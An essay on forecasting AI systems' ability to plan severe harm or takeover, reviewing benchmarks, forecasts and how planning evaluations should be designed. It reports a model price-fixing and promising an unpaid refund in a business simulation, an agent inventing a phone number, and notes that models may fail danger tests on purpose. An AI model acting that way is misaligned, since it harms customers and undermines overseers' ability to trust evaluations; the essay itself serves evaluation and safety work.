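Nobody can run a field trial of a plan to cause severe harm, so forecasters have to estimate dangerous planning ability from other evidence, much of it about well-defined problems. Dangerous planning ability means being able to form and carry out a long plan that could cause severe harm, in a world that reacts and gives little feedback. The extreme case is an AI takeover. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

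### What a dangerous plan requires

Such a plan would combine checkable work with ill-structured work:

| What the plan needs | Kind of work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | Checkable | An attempt to use a flaw works or fails, often within seconds |
| Writing code | Checkable | Tests show whether the code runs correctly |
| Obtaining money | Mixed | Anyone can read a bank balance, but customers and partners react |
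| Winning people's help | Ill-structured | People hide their doubts and change their minds |
| Strategy against opponents | Ill-structured | Opponents adapt once they notice the plan |
| Judging what will work without a trial | Ill-structured | The planner may get only one attempt |

If a plan works only when every step succeeds, its weakest steps largely determine its chance of success. Suppose a plan has five checkable steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and three steps that require judgment, each with a 30% chance. If the steps are independent, the whole plan succeeds about 2% of the time. Perfecting the checkable steps would raise that only to 2.7%, while doubling the chance of success at each judgment step would raise it to 17%.

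A planner can sometimes avoid its weak points, though. An attacker who can't talk an employee into revealing a password might find a flaw in the software instead. Excellent skill at tasks with checkable results could therefore make some plans feasible even if the planner's judgment stayed poor.

### Tests with customers, opponents and defenders

Researchers test parts of this ability in simulations and games. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year, setting prices and haggling with suppliers by email. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, the best result at the time. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. Opus 4.6 also fixed prices with competitors and promised a refund that it never paid, so some of its profit came from behaviour that real customers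 and regulators would punish. Journalists persuaded an AI agent running a real shop to give away its stock, which suggests that simulated customers are easier to handle than determined people.

AI systems can sometimes do well against opponents who react. Lee notes that DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi by playing millions of games against itself, since a practice game is the same as a real one. In 2022 Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate to make and break alliances. Cicero was built for that one game and had learned from tens of thousands of games between people. No comparable collection of examples exists for seizing control of a company or a country.

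Tests of hacking involve longer sequences of steps. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders responding to the attack, so the test measured mostly the checkable part of the work. Ryan Greenblatt likewise reports in the Redwood Research post that, in his own trials with Opus 4.6, he found models quite good at working through such tasks alone, partly because they know so much about the field.

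Forecasting tests whether a model can judge what will happen without trying it. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Adjusted for question difficulty, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.081 and the best model's was 0.101, where lower is better. From the trend, the institute projected that models would match the superforecasters around November 2026. Developers have released much stronger models since the comparison, so the 2025 gap is a poor guide to how current models would perform.

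All these tests have a clear measure of success, such as a bank balance, a win or a Brier score. They add people who react or outcomes that are delayed, but the goal is still fixed in advance. Most also let the developer run the model many times and learn from the results, which a planner with only one chance could not do.

### Turning a gap in ability into a delay

A gap in ability matters to forecasters mainly because of how long it would last. Suppose that the time horizon on ill-structured tasks is shorter than on checkable tasks by a factor k, and that both horizons double every D months. Ill-structured tasks then reach any given length later than checkable ones, by:

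delay = D × log₂ k

The term log₂ k is the number of doublings needed to close a k-fold gap. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. With Greenblatt's factor of 20, the ill-structured horizon reaches the current benchmark horizon after 4.3 doublings, or about 15 months.

If the ill-structured horizon grows more slowly, its own doubling time goes into the formula. The result is then how long it takes to reach the length that checkable tasks have reached today:

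| Factor between the horizons | Ill-structured horizon doubles every 3.5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5 months | 11 months |
| 20 | 15 months | 30 months |
| 60 | 21 months | 41 months |
| 1,000 | 35 months | 70 months |

In the slower case, the gap also widens. If horizons double every 3.5 months on checkable tasks and every 7 months on ill-structured ones, a 20-fold gap grows to about 66-fold in a year. The delay between reaching a given task length on checkable tasks and reaching it on ill-structured ones grows by 3.5 months with each doubling of that length.

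When growth is this fast, even a very large factor produces a delay of only a few years, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the factor. If both horizons double every 3.5 months, raising the factor from 20 to 1,000 adds less than two years. The growth rate matters more, since halving it doubles the delay.

The 15-month figure is an illustration because Greenblatt's factor of 20 doesn't measure the gap between easily checked software tasks and ill-structured work. It compares those software tasks with METR's suite, which is also scored automatically. His further factor of two or three for tasks inside AI companies raises the total to 40 to 60 and the delay to 19 to 21 months, but those tasks still don't include outwitting an opponent.

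Nobody has measured the factor for strategy against human opponents. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a factor of 1,000 would be unsurprising. It also warned in May that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A time horizon may not be well defined for a plan with no agreed test of success.

### Whether the gap is constant or growing

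Several results are consistent with a constant ratio between models' time horizons on benchmarks and on messier work. Models improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves of METR's original tasks. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons were very different. OpenAI's data on its own agents also imply a doubling time close to METR's. Greenblatt saw no sign that the gap between METR's suite and tasks inside companies was growing quickly.

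But Greenblatt also thought that models' judgment was improving much more slowly than their general skill as agents. He thought this was because judgment comes mostly from pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, unless the developer trains the model on the field in question. He guessed that progress from pretraining was two to three times slower than AI progress overall. If horizons on judgment-heavy tasks grew that much more slowly, they would double every 7 to 10.5 months, and a 20-fold gap would take 30 to 45 months to close. METR's study of maintainers is consistent with this, since merge rates rose more slowly than automated scores, but the difference was too uncertain to be conclusive.

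The evidence for a constant factor comes almost entirely from computer tasks with a clear result, so it supports a short delay for somewhat untidy office and programming work. The evidence for slower growth concerns work closer to what a dangerous plan requires, but it consists largely of one experienced user's impressions.

The length of task that models can finish may not keep growing exponentially either. An agent that can notice and repair all its mistakes can finish a task of any length, so beyond some point each doubling should come more easily than the last. Greenblatt believes models have already reached this point on easily checked software tasks. That would widen the gap between those tasks and ill-structured ones for now. If models later learned to notice their mistakes in ill-structured work, the gap could close much faster than the formula predicts.

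### Faster progress on well-specified tasks

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR staff had spent eleven weeks inside the company, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data.

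The public part of the evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores:

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic says in the report that it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR also notes that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

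Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the finding extends to more complex work. This greatly affects the delay. If progress on every kind of task became twice as fast, a 15-month delay would shrink to seven and a half months. If only progress on checkable tasks sped up, ill-structured ones would still need 15 months to reach today's checkable level, and by then the gap between them would have grown from a factor of 20 to a factor of 400. METR's tests of judgment, in which models designed evaluations and rated philosophical arguments, give some reason to expect uneven progress. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the CRUX trials, told MIT Technology Review that the poor results on open-ended tasks were no surprise.

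Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

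### From checkable skills to AI research

These findings matter for forecasts of dangerous planning because, according to one argument, skill at checkable tasks may be enough to bring it about. Models that are very good at programming could speed up AI research, which could then produce models with good judgment. Today's weakness at ill-structured work would then offer little protection, because later models would soon lack it.

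Cotra estimates how much faster researchers must already be working. The estimate has three steps:

1. AI progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If each used to contribute half, and computing power grows no faster than before, software progress must triple for the total to double.
2. Researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as their own labour. If software progress is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power, tripling it takes nine times the labour.
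3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so maintaining the faster pace takes still more.

Cotra gets a speed-up of four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty in the first two steps, and perhaps ten after the third. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12. That agreement is weak support, because developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The result also depends heavily on the square root. If labour mattered three times as much as computing power, tripling software progress would take only about 4.3 times the labour.

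How far this can go depends on how much of AI research is checkable. Greenblatt counts some of it, such as writing a faster version of an experiment from a precise specification, building internal tools, and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. Most research at AI companies isn't checkable, because the experiments are expensive or take judgment to choose and interpret. He therefore expected great skill at checkable software to give a moderate speed-up before other work became the bottleneck. Slower steps limit the gain, as they do with software releases. Kwa notes that if a researcher spends half their time on work other than coding, and that work gets no faster, even instant coding can at most double their output.

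Greenblatt also gives a reason to expect faster progress. As he understands it, much current progress comes from fairly unexciting research, so models that work as very fast engineers with mediocre judgment could speed it up a lot. People would supply the ideas, and models might carry out months of work on each. He thought models were at least several years away, at the current rate, from matching the best experts' judgment about expensive experiments, but a large speed-up may not require such good judgment.

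*我们距离RSI还有多远？*, by 张, summarises a conversation in which three AI researchers discussed the remaining obstacles with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Charlie O'Neill distinguished research with a measurable target from science whose goal nobody can state in advance. His example was the decision to train a model to predict the next word of a large body of text, at a time when DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games. No existing target would have led a researcher from games to next-word prediction. Beren Millidge added that a self-improving system would have to keep setting goals and judging its results for a long time without going astray. Even so, all three thought that AI could plausibly make researchers ten times as productive within two years.

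The AI-research route is therefore credible but incomplete. METR's finding is evidence that checkable skills already speed up some AI research. The two papers that agents wrote in CRUX's trial are evidence that models are still bad at choosing and abandoning ideas, though those agents ran on an older model. Faster research also has not been shown to improve models' judgment as much as their benchmark scores. Researchers can easily tell whether a change helps with mathematics but not whether it helps with strategy, so they may use much of the extra speed to improve what they can measure.

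### When people supply the structure

A model doesn't need good judgment if a person provides it. Someone could choose the goal, divide up the work and decide when to change course, leaving the model with checkable tasks. Greenblatt's software trials worked partly this way, with a little guidance at the start. He expected 15 minutes of tips a day to help much more, because agents often made mistakes that were obvious to someone who barely knew the project.

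Misuse of AI by people is a nearer danger than a model that plans alone, at least where most of the work can be checked. A criminal group already has goals and some knowledge of its victims. If it lacks skilled programmers, a model can do the programming without being good at strategy. However, a capable model does not make a weak strategist better at strategy, and Greenblatt found that models were not very good at using advice.

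The argument is weaker for harms that depend on physical work. In the laboratory biology trial, models that scored very well on written tests gave novices little measurable help. People can supply the structure only if they understand the task well enough to notice what is missing.

### What forecasters conclude

Forecasters who have seen much of the same evidence still reach very different conclusions:

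| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | AI more valuable than all the people in AI research: median early 2031. The same for industry, strategy and war: median late 2034. |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers good enough to replace all human ones: likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown. |
| Christiano, November 2026 | One chance in three of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. |
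| Lee, November 2026 | No massive disruption of most other professions in 2027 or 2028. |

Greenblatt had raised his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. One of his main reasons was that models had succeeded on large projects whose results can be checked. His date for strategy and war is later both because AI lacks judgment and because that milestone also requires AI to run factories and mines. The forecasts are now somewhat dated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

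METR's estimate also led the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, to revise its forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group's most bullish member had previously given a 50% chance of such AI researchers before 2029. After watching progress on checkable problems, the podcaster Patel similarly moved his forecast of superintelligence from most of a decade away to 2030 or earlier, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Both forecasts rely on the AI-research route, so both would be too early if judgment turned out to be the bottleneck.

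Christiano's warning concerns danger more directly. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he puts the risk of a takeover within a year nearer to 10% than 1%. According to Wells, he thinks the risk over three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano helped invent the training of models on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, so he knows the methods well. But his estimates are still judgments that no test could confirm in advance.

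Christiano and Lee disagree about how much a lack of real-world practice would limit AI. Lee's sim-to-real argument is that AI will be slow to learn work that nobody can simulate. A developer can pay people to demonstrate the work or let an imperfect system learn on the job, but both take much longer than simulation. Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have little chance of controlling.

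Lee's argument fits the modest effect of AI on law, sales and architecture so far. But a few systems could still become dangerous early even if professions adopt AI slowly, because an attacker may need only one success in many attempts, while a law firm needs an assistant that is reliable with ordinary clients. This distinction also partly answers Patel's question to Christiano about why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Revenue depends on how many customers can use a model reliably, which can lag behind the model's best performance.

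Past forecasts give some reason to doubt predictions of long delays. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

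FrontierMath consists of checkable problems, so underestimating progress on it is no evidence that people underestimate progress in strategy. Superforecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue, which depends on how useful models are to customers, though mostly for programming and other work that models already do well. Todd's results are a good reason to widen the range of plausible dates for dangerous planning and to take early dates seriously, but they can't show how much earlier the central estimate should be.

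### The costs of false reassurance and false alarm

With forecasts this far apart, a government or developer has to decide what to do before it knows who is right. A precaution is worth its cost if:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance of the disaster without the precaution, r is the share of that risk the precaution removes, L is the loss from the disaster and C is the cost of the precaution. If L is 1,000 units, C is 10 and r is a fifth, the precaution is worth taking when p is above 5%. Someone who accepts Christiano's 10% would take it, and someone who puts the risk at 1% would not, even if they agree about everything else.

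A government that restricts a harmless model can lift the restriction once better evidence arrives. But if a developer wrongly declares a model safe and people lose control of it, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. It makes sense to act on even a fairly small probability of a loss that large and permanent.

False alarms can still do harm. A long pause could delay medical research, and a developer that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Repeated warnings about dangers that don't appear also make people less likely to heed the next warning. This is a reason to prefer precautions that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, such as better protection of model weights (the files that contain a trained model). Christiano wants AI companies to go further and pause improvements in their algorithms until they can secure their weights and research secrets. He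 argues that slowing down later would be harder, because powerful systems might leak or be stolen while a company held them back.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how a reassurance can be partly right. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low, so a company that waits for clear signs of danger before declaring a threshold crossed loses much of the time the threshold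 was meant to provide.

Forecasters may raise a false alarm if they treat a high mathematics score as proof of strategic skill. They may also give false reassurance if they treat a poor result in a business simulation as proof of safety, because the same model could still find software flaws for a criminal or speed up the research that produces its successor.

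## How evaluations should be designed

Both errors come from treating a score as evidence about an ability that the test didn't measure. Better design makes them less likely, but nearly every improvement makes an evaluation more expensive, slower or less practical for comparing many models.

### Present practice

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

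| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The 53.4% is a lenient count, because it includes papers that only argued that their design captured what users want. Many benchmark builders also used whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on it doesn't predict how the model will handle larger numbers.

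The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which now include some of the best known. But some of its recommendations take almost no effort to follow, such as reporting the margin of error. For a score of 60% on 100 tasks, that is about 10 points either way, which takes a minute to calculate. Other recommendations, such as choosing tasks that represent the whole field and keeping some of them secret, take much more work.

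### Checking whether a new benchmark adds anything

A benchmark's name does not reliably indicate what it measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the ability each was meant to test. They used a method from psychology based on the idea that two tests of the same ability should rank people similarly even if their formats differ, while tests of different abilities should agree less.

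When benchmarks were grouped by the ability they test, such as reasoning or knowledge, their rankings of models often agreed as well across groups as within them. In some cases, a shared format mattered more than a shared subject. One widely reported test of social bias, when scored by accuracy, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. All 56 benchmarks used single exchanges, so the results may not hold for long agent tasks. Still, designers of planning tests should measure planning in at least two formats to find out whether the format is producing the ranking.

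Zhu proposes a protocol that a builder can apply to scores and release dates from a public leaderboard:

1. Collect many models' scores on the new benchmark and on an existing set of benchmarks.
2. For the structural test, subtract from each score the amount that the model's release date would predict, then run a factor analysis on what is left. The new benchmark passes if it separates from the general factor.
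3. For the predictive test, hide the new benchmark's scores and predict them in two ways, from several factors behind the other benchmarks and from their plain average. Recalculate the factors each time without the models used for checking. The benchmark passes if the factors predict better and the confidence interval for the improvement excludes zero.

| Result | Zhu's interpretation |
|---|---|
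| Passes both | The benchmark adds an ability of its own |
| Passes only the predictive test | It shares something with other benchmarks that their average misses, but forms no separate factor |
| Passes neither | It measures the general progress of models again |

The economic benchmarks in Zhu's own data passed only the predictive test. The protocol would be useful for filtering the many near-duplicates out of leaderboards, but it could wrongly reject a good test of ill-structured work. The first benchmark to measure an ability could fail both tests because no existing benchmark would share a factor with it or predict it well. Zhu accepts that such a benchmark needs an external criterion, meaning a result from outside the leaderboard, such as how well the same models later do real work.

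The protocol also requires scores from many models. Zhu's dataset had 96 complete rows of scores. Having an agent publish an iPhone app cost roughly $1,000, and at that price one trial per row would cost $96,000.

### Hardt's case for repair

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes computer scientist Moritz Hardt's view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". Hardt sets out his argument in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems). In the 2010s, image-recognition models that did better on the ImageNet benchmark also did better on many other sets of images, including one designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible. The models' accuracy changed from one set to the next, but their ranking largely stayed the same. Hardt therefore regards rankings,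 not scores, as the main thing that science gets from benchmarks.

Language models' benchmark scores are hard to compare fairly because the models learn from huge amounts of web text, and some have seen far more material like the test than others. Hardt compares them to students who prepared unequally for an exam. He proposes giving every model the same relevant training just before the test.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's practice questions before running the tests. Two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time without the practice and about 88% of the time with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. In the two-part model of scores, equal practice shrinks the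 differences in test-specific skill (S), so the ranking depends more on general ability (G).

This is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement among benchmarks, but weaker evidence that the remedy would work for ill-structured tasks. Most of the 24 benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the models were all small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The method also requires the ability to retrain the model and at least 1,000 practice examples, and nobody has 1,000 marked examples of rescuing a failing company. Even where the remedy works, it only corrects how models rank against each other. A government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous needs to know how capable it is in absolute terms.

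### Tests that become training material

Once a realistic test is public, developers can train on it or on tasks like it. A researcher at METR concludes that an automatically graded test will overstate real-world performance unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones AI companies build for training. This is difficult because those companies have far more money than the test's builder.

Keeping a test secret only partly protects it, because developers can still train on similar tasks. In a 2026 Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads the organisation's work on benchmarks, says that a hidden test should also have a low profile, so that developers have little reason to target it. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions. OpenAI needed the tasks and their tests to audit two coding benchmarks.

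Burnham suggests keeping two unrelated tests hidden, such as one of dull office work and one of newly released video games, and checking whether scores on both rise together. If they do, general improvement is a more likely cause than practice on either test. This is sensible, but two tests are a small sample, and a joint rise would not prove that skills transfer between tasks.

### Grading work that has no answer key

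The most trustworthy way to grade open-ended work is to ask experts who don't know who or what produced it. Burnham cites the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example to follow, since it graded AI-written proofs that Google submitted anonymously. Two judges mark each proof using a detailed guide, revise the guide when an unexpected solution turns up, and resolve disagreements through discussion. He suggests borrowing other existing systems, such as short-story competitions and scientific peer review.

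This used to be impractical because benchmarks with a thousand questions would have taken too much expert time. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski points out that some recent trials cost tens of thousands of dollars to produce a single piece of work, so an expert's fee adds little. Finding experts is still difficult, since some academic fields already lack reviewers. Burnham thinks AI companies' money could help with that.

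The graders should also see human work, mixed in without labels. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes, so it would be misleading to expect 100% from a model. The human baseline also depends on who is hired and how their times are averaged. METR's researcher notes that top engineers would finish its tasks faster than the professionals it hired, and that a different way of averaging people's times would raise the average by about 25%. An evaluator should report who the people were, what they were paid to do and how many gave up.

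AI judges are cheaper than human graders, but they introduce noise and bias. Zhou and Shbita (2026) report in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* that scores on one benchmark varied by up to 2% when the same judge graded the same answers repeatedly. Averaging several gradings would remove most of this noise, but it can't remove bias. For example, the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index accepted two to three times as much of the newest models' work as human graders did.

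Researchers can correct for a judge's bias by comparing some of its grades with human ones. But this saves at most half of the human grading when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, according to Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In that case, an evaluation that would need 200 expert grades without a judge would still need at least 100 with one.

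Simple automatic checks have a different flaw, since they can give credit to meaningless answers. Zhou and Shbita tested a dummy model that answered every request with the letters AAA. It scored 17.55 on a popular test of instruction-following, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model. It scored this well because the test checks features such as length and the presence of certain words. Zhou and Shbita recommend using a program to check whatever it can, asking AI judges narrow questions about the rest, and reporting each criterion separately.

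In their example, a model turns a description into a diagram. Better prompts raised one small model's score for logic from 58.9 to 73.9, but its combined score fell. A developer who saw only the combined score would have rejected a useful change. Separate scores are harder to put on a leaderboard, and somebody still has to weigh them to make a decision. But in a planning test, a combined score could hide that a model writes clear, well-costed plans for the wrong problem.

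### Average success or the most a model can do

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish two aims that call for different tests:

| | Average success | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester wants to know | How often the model succeeds in ordinary use | Whether it can succeed at all with good support |
| Number of tasks | Many | One or a few |
| Human help | None, or what a normal user would give | Allowed for obstacles unrelated to the ability |
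| Budget | What a normal user would spend | Enough that more would make little difference |
| Main use | Buying and everyday deployment | Early warning |

An average score can hide an important ability. A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. That makes it useful to someone who loses nothing when an attempt fails, even though an employer would call it useless. Bean and colleagues mention a study in which repeated attempts revealed this pattern, and the best results came from answers that the model rarely gave.

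Evaluations meant to give early warning need to measure the upper bound of what models can do. Because costs fall and models improve, many people may soon be able to get cheaply what an expert team can get from a model today with a large budget. Kapoor and colleagues see the time in between as a chance for institutions to prepare. A test of average success would detect the ability only once it had become common, when much of that time had passed.

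However, the upper bound is a poor guide to ordinary use, and it can also mislead about danger. The calculation with 50 attempts assumes that a failure doesn't affect later attempts. If a failed attempt would alert opponents, there may be only one attempt, and the 5% is the relevant figure. A danger evaluation should report both numbers, along with the kind of plan each applies to.

### Running an open-world trial

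Long trials in real settings are suited to estimating the upper bound, but a single trial is easy to misread. Kapoor and colleagues draw several lessons from their own and others' work.

Before a trial, evaluators should write down what they are measuring and what help they will allow. Solving a CAPTCHA for the agent doesn't invalidate the result, but suggesting a better strategy does. Evaluators should log every intervention and the reason for it so that readers can judge how much the agent did alone.

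A dry run exposes faults in the equipment before they can ruin the result. The team did two dry runs before the iPhone app trial, without contacting Apple in either. Setting up the agent took about eight hours of human work and $50.

A person or an automated monitor should watch what the agent does during the trial. The app agent's invented phone number was discovered only in a later review, so Kapoor and colleagues suggest having a second agent flag strange actions as they happen. They also want evaluators to report the cost and, if possible, how much further the agent would have got with a larger budget.

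After an evaluation, the team should read the logs and publish them. The log of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (short pieces of text), too much for anyone to read in full, and automated searches miss things. Publishing the logs lets other people look for what the team missed. It may also expose private information or show attackers a method that works, so a team testing for dangerous capabilities may have to limit access to trusted reviewers.

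Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it was being tested. They think models are increasingly able to detect a test anyway, and an agent that succeeds has shown the ability whether or not it knew about the test. But a model that recognises a test for dangerous abilities might fail it on purpose, so a failure is weaker evidence than a success.

### What a danger threshold can rest on

Developers and governments set thresholds at which a model's abilities trigger stronger precautions. A high score on closed tests can't show that a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous planning, but it is a good reason to run the more expensive tests.

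A low score can't show that the model is below the threshold unless the testers tried hard to bring out its best. Before they rely on a low score, they should be able to answer yes to these questions:

- Did results stop improving when the model got more time, money and attempts?
- Did the testers remove obstacles that a real user could easily get round?
- Do the logs show that the model failed at planning, and not at logging in?
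- Did the model get practice on similar, harmless tasks first?

The last question applies Hardt's remedy to elicitation. Practice may improve the model's planning, so the testers should keep the trained copy secure and delete it afterwards.

A small number of open-world trials provides only weak statistical evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and below 1% takes 299. Measuring very high success rates also takes many trials. A METR researcher estimates that finding the length of task a model completes 99% of the time would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths.

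The threshold also has to be well below the dangerous level. Suppose a developer tests its models every four months and needs six months to install better security. Up to ten months could pass between a test in which a model falls just short of the threshold and when the new security is ready. If the length of the plans that models can carry out doubles every 3.5 months, it would grow about sevenfold over those ten months, so the threshold should be about a seventh of the dangerous length. If it doubles every seven months, the threshold could be a little over a third of the dangerous length. A lower threshold causes more false alarms, so the first warning should trigger only cheap and reversible precautions.

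### A worked design for one planning evaluation

Suppose a testing organisation wants to know whether a new model can plan against people who react to what it does. It can't test a harmful plan, so it uses small online products that are losing customers, like the note-taking app, as a harmless substitute. The figures in this example are invented.

1. **Checkable tasks.** The model does 100 short jobs from the same line of work, such as counting lost users, fixing bugs and costing new features. A program grades them. This stage is cheap enough to run on every model.
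2. **Elicitation.** Two engineers spend two weeks improving the model's prompts and tools, using practice products that do not appear in the test.
3. **Plans.** The owners of 20 products each supply a short request and a folder of records. The model writes a plan for each product, and so does an experienced manager. Both can send the owner written questions. Two other managers grade every plan without knowing who wrote it, and a third settles disagreements. They give separate marks for finding the real problem, choosing workable steps, anticipating rivals and avoiding permanent mistakes, and say whether they would adopt the plan.
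4. **Live trials.** Four more owners let the agent run their product for eight weeks with $2,000 to spend, while a paid human team tries to win the same customers. Staff may solve CAPTCHAs, sign documents and restart crashed software, but may not offer ideas. The owner must approve anything that can't be undone, and a refused request counts as a mistake. Managers who read the full record decide whether the agent's own actions left the product in a better position.

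The organisation does a dry run of the live stage with its own staff as customers. It also publishes its reading of the possible results before it starts:

| Checkable tasks | Plans | Live trials | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Far below the managers' | All fail | No sign of the ability, provided the logs show failures of judgment |
| High | Close to the managers' | All fail | Early warning: the model can form plans but not yet carry them out |
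| High | Any | At least one succeeds | The model can do this at least sometimes, so precautions should increase |
| Low | Close to the managers' | Any | Checkable tasks are a poor filter for deciding which models get the full test |

If everyone's time costs $100 an hour, the managers' plans cost $16,000 (eight hours each), the grading $8,000 (an hour per grader per plan) and the elicitation $16,000. If each live trial requires $3,000 of model use, the $2,000 budget and 100 hours of staff time, the four trials cost $60,000, bringing the total to $100,000.

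This design gives only a rough answer. If the graders would adopt 60% of the managers' plans and 30% of the model's, the margin of error on the 30-point gap would be about 29 points. Using 80 products would halve the margin and add $72,000 to the cost. If all four live trials failed, that would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 53%, so any reassurance would have to come from the plans and the logs.

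The stand-in is also limited because a paid rival competes for customers but does not try to shut the agent down. Saving a small business therefore does not show that a model could outwit a government. The organisation could make the opponents stronger in later rounds, but the results would no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

Results from one model can't show whether the cheap first stage predicts the expensive ones. To find out, the organisation would have to put perhaps a dozen models through all four stages, close enough together that developers had no time to train on the cases. The managers' plans would need writing and grading only once, so the exercise would cost just under $1 million. It would also require 48 owners willing to hand their product to an AI for eight weeks.
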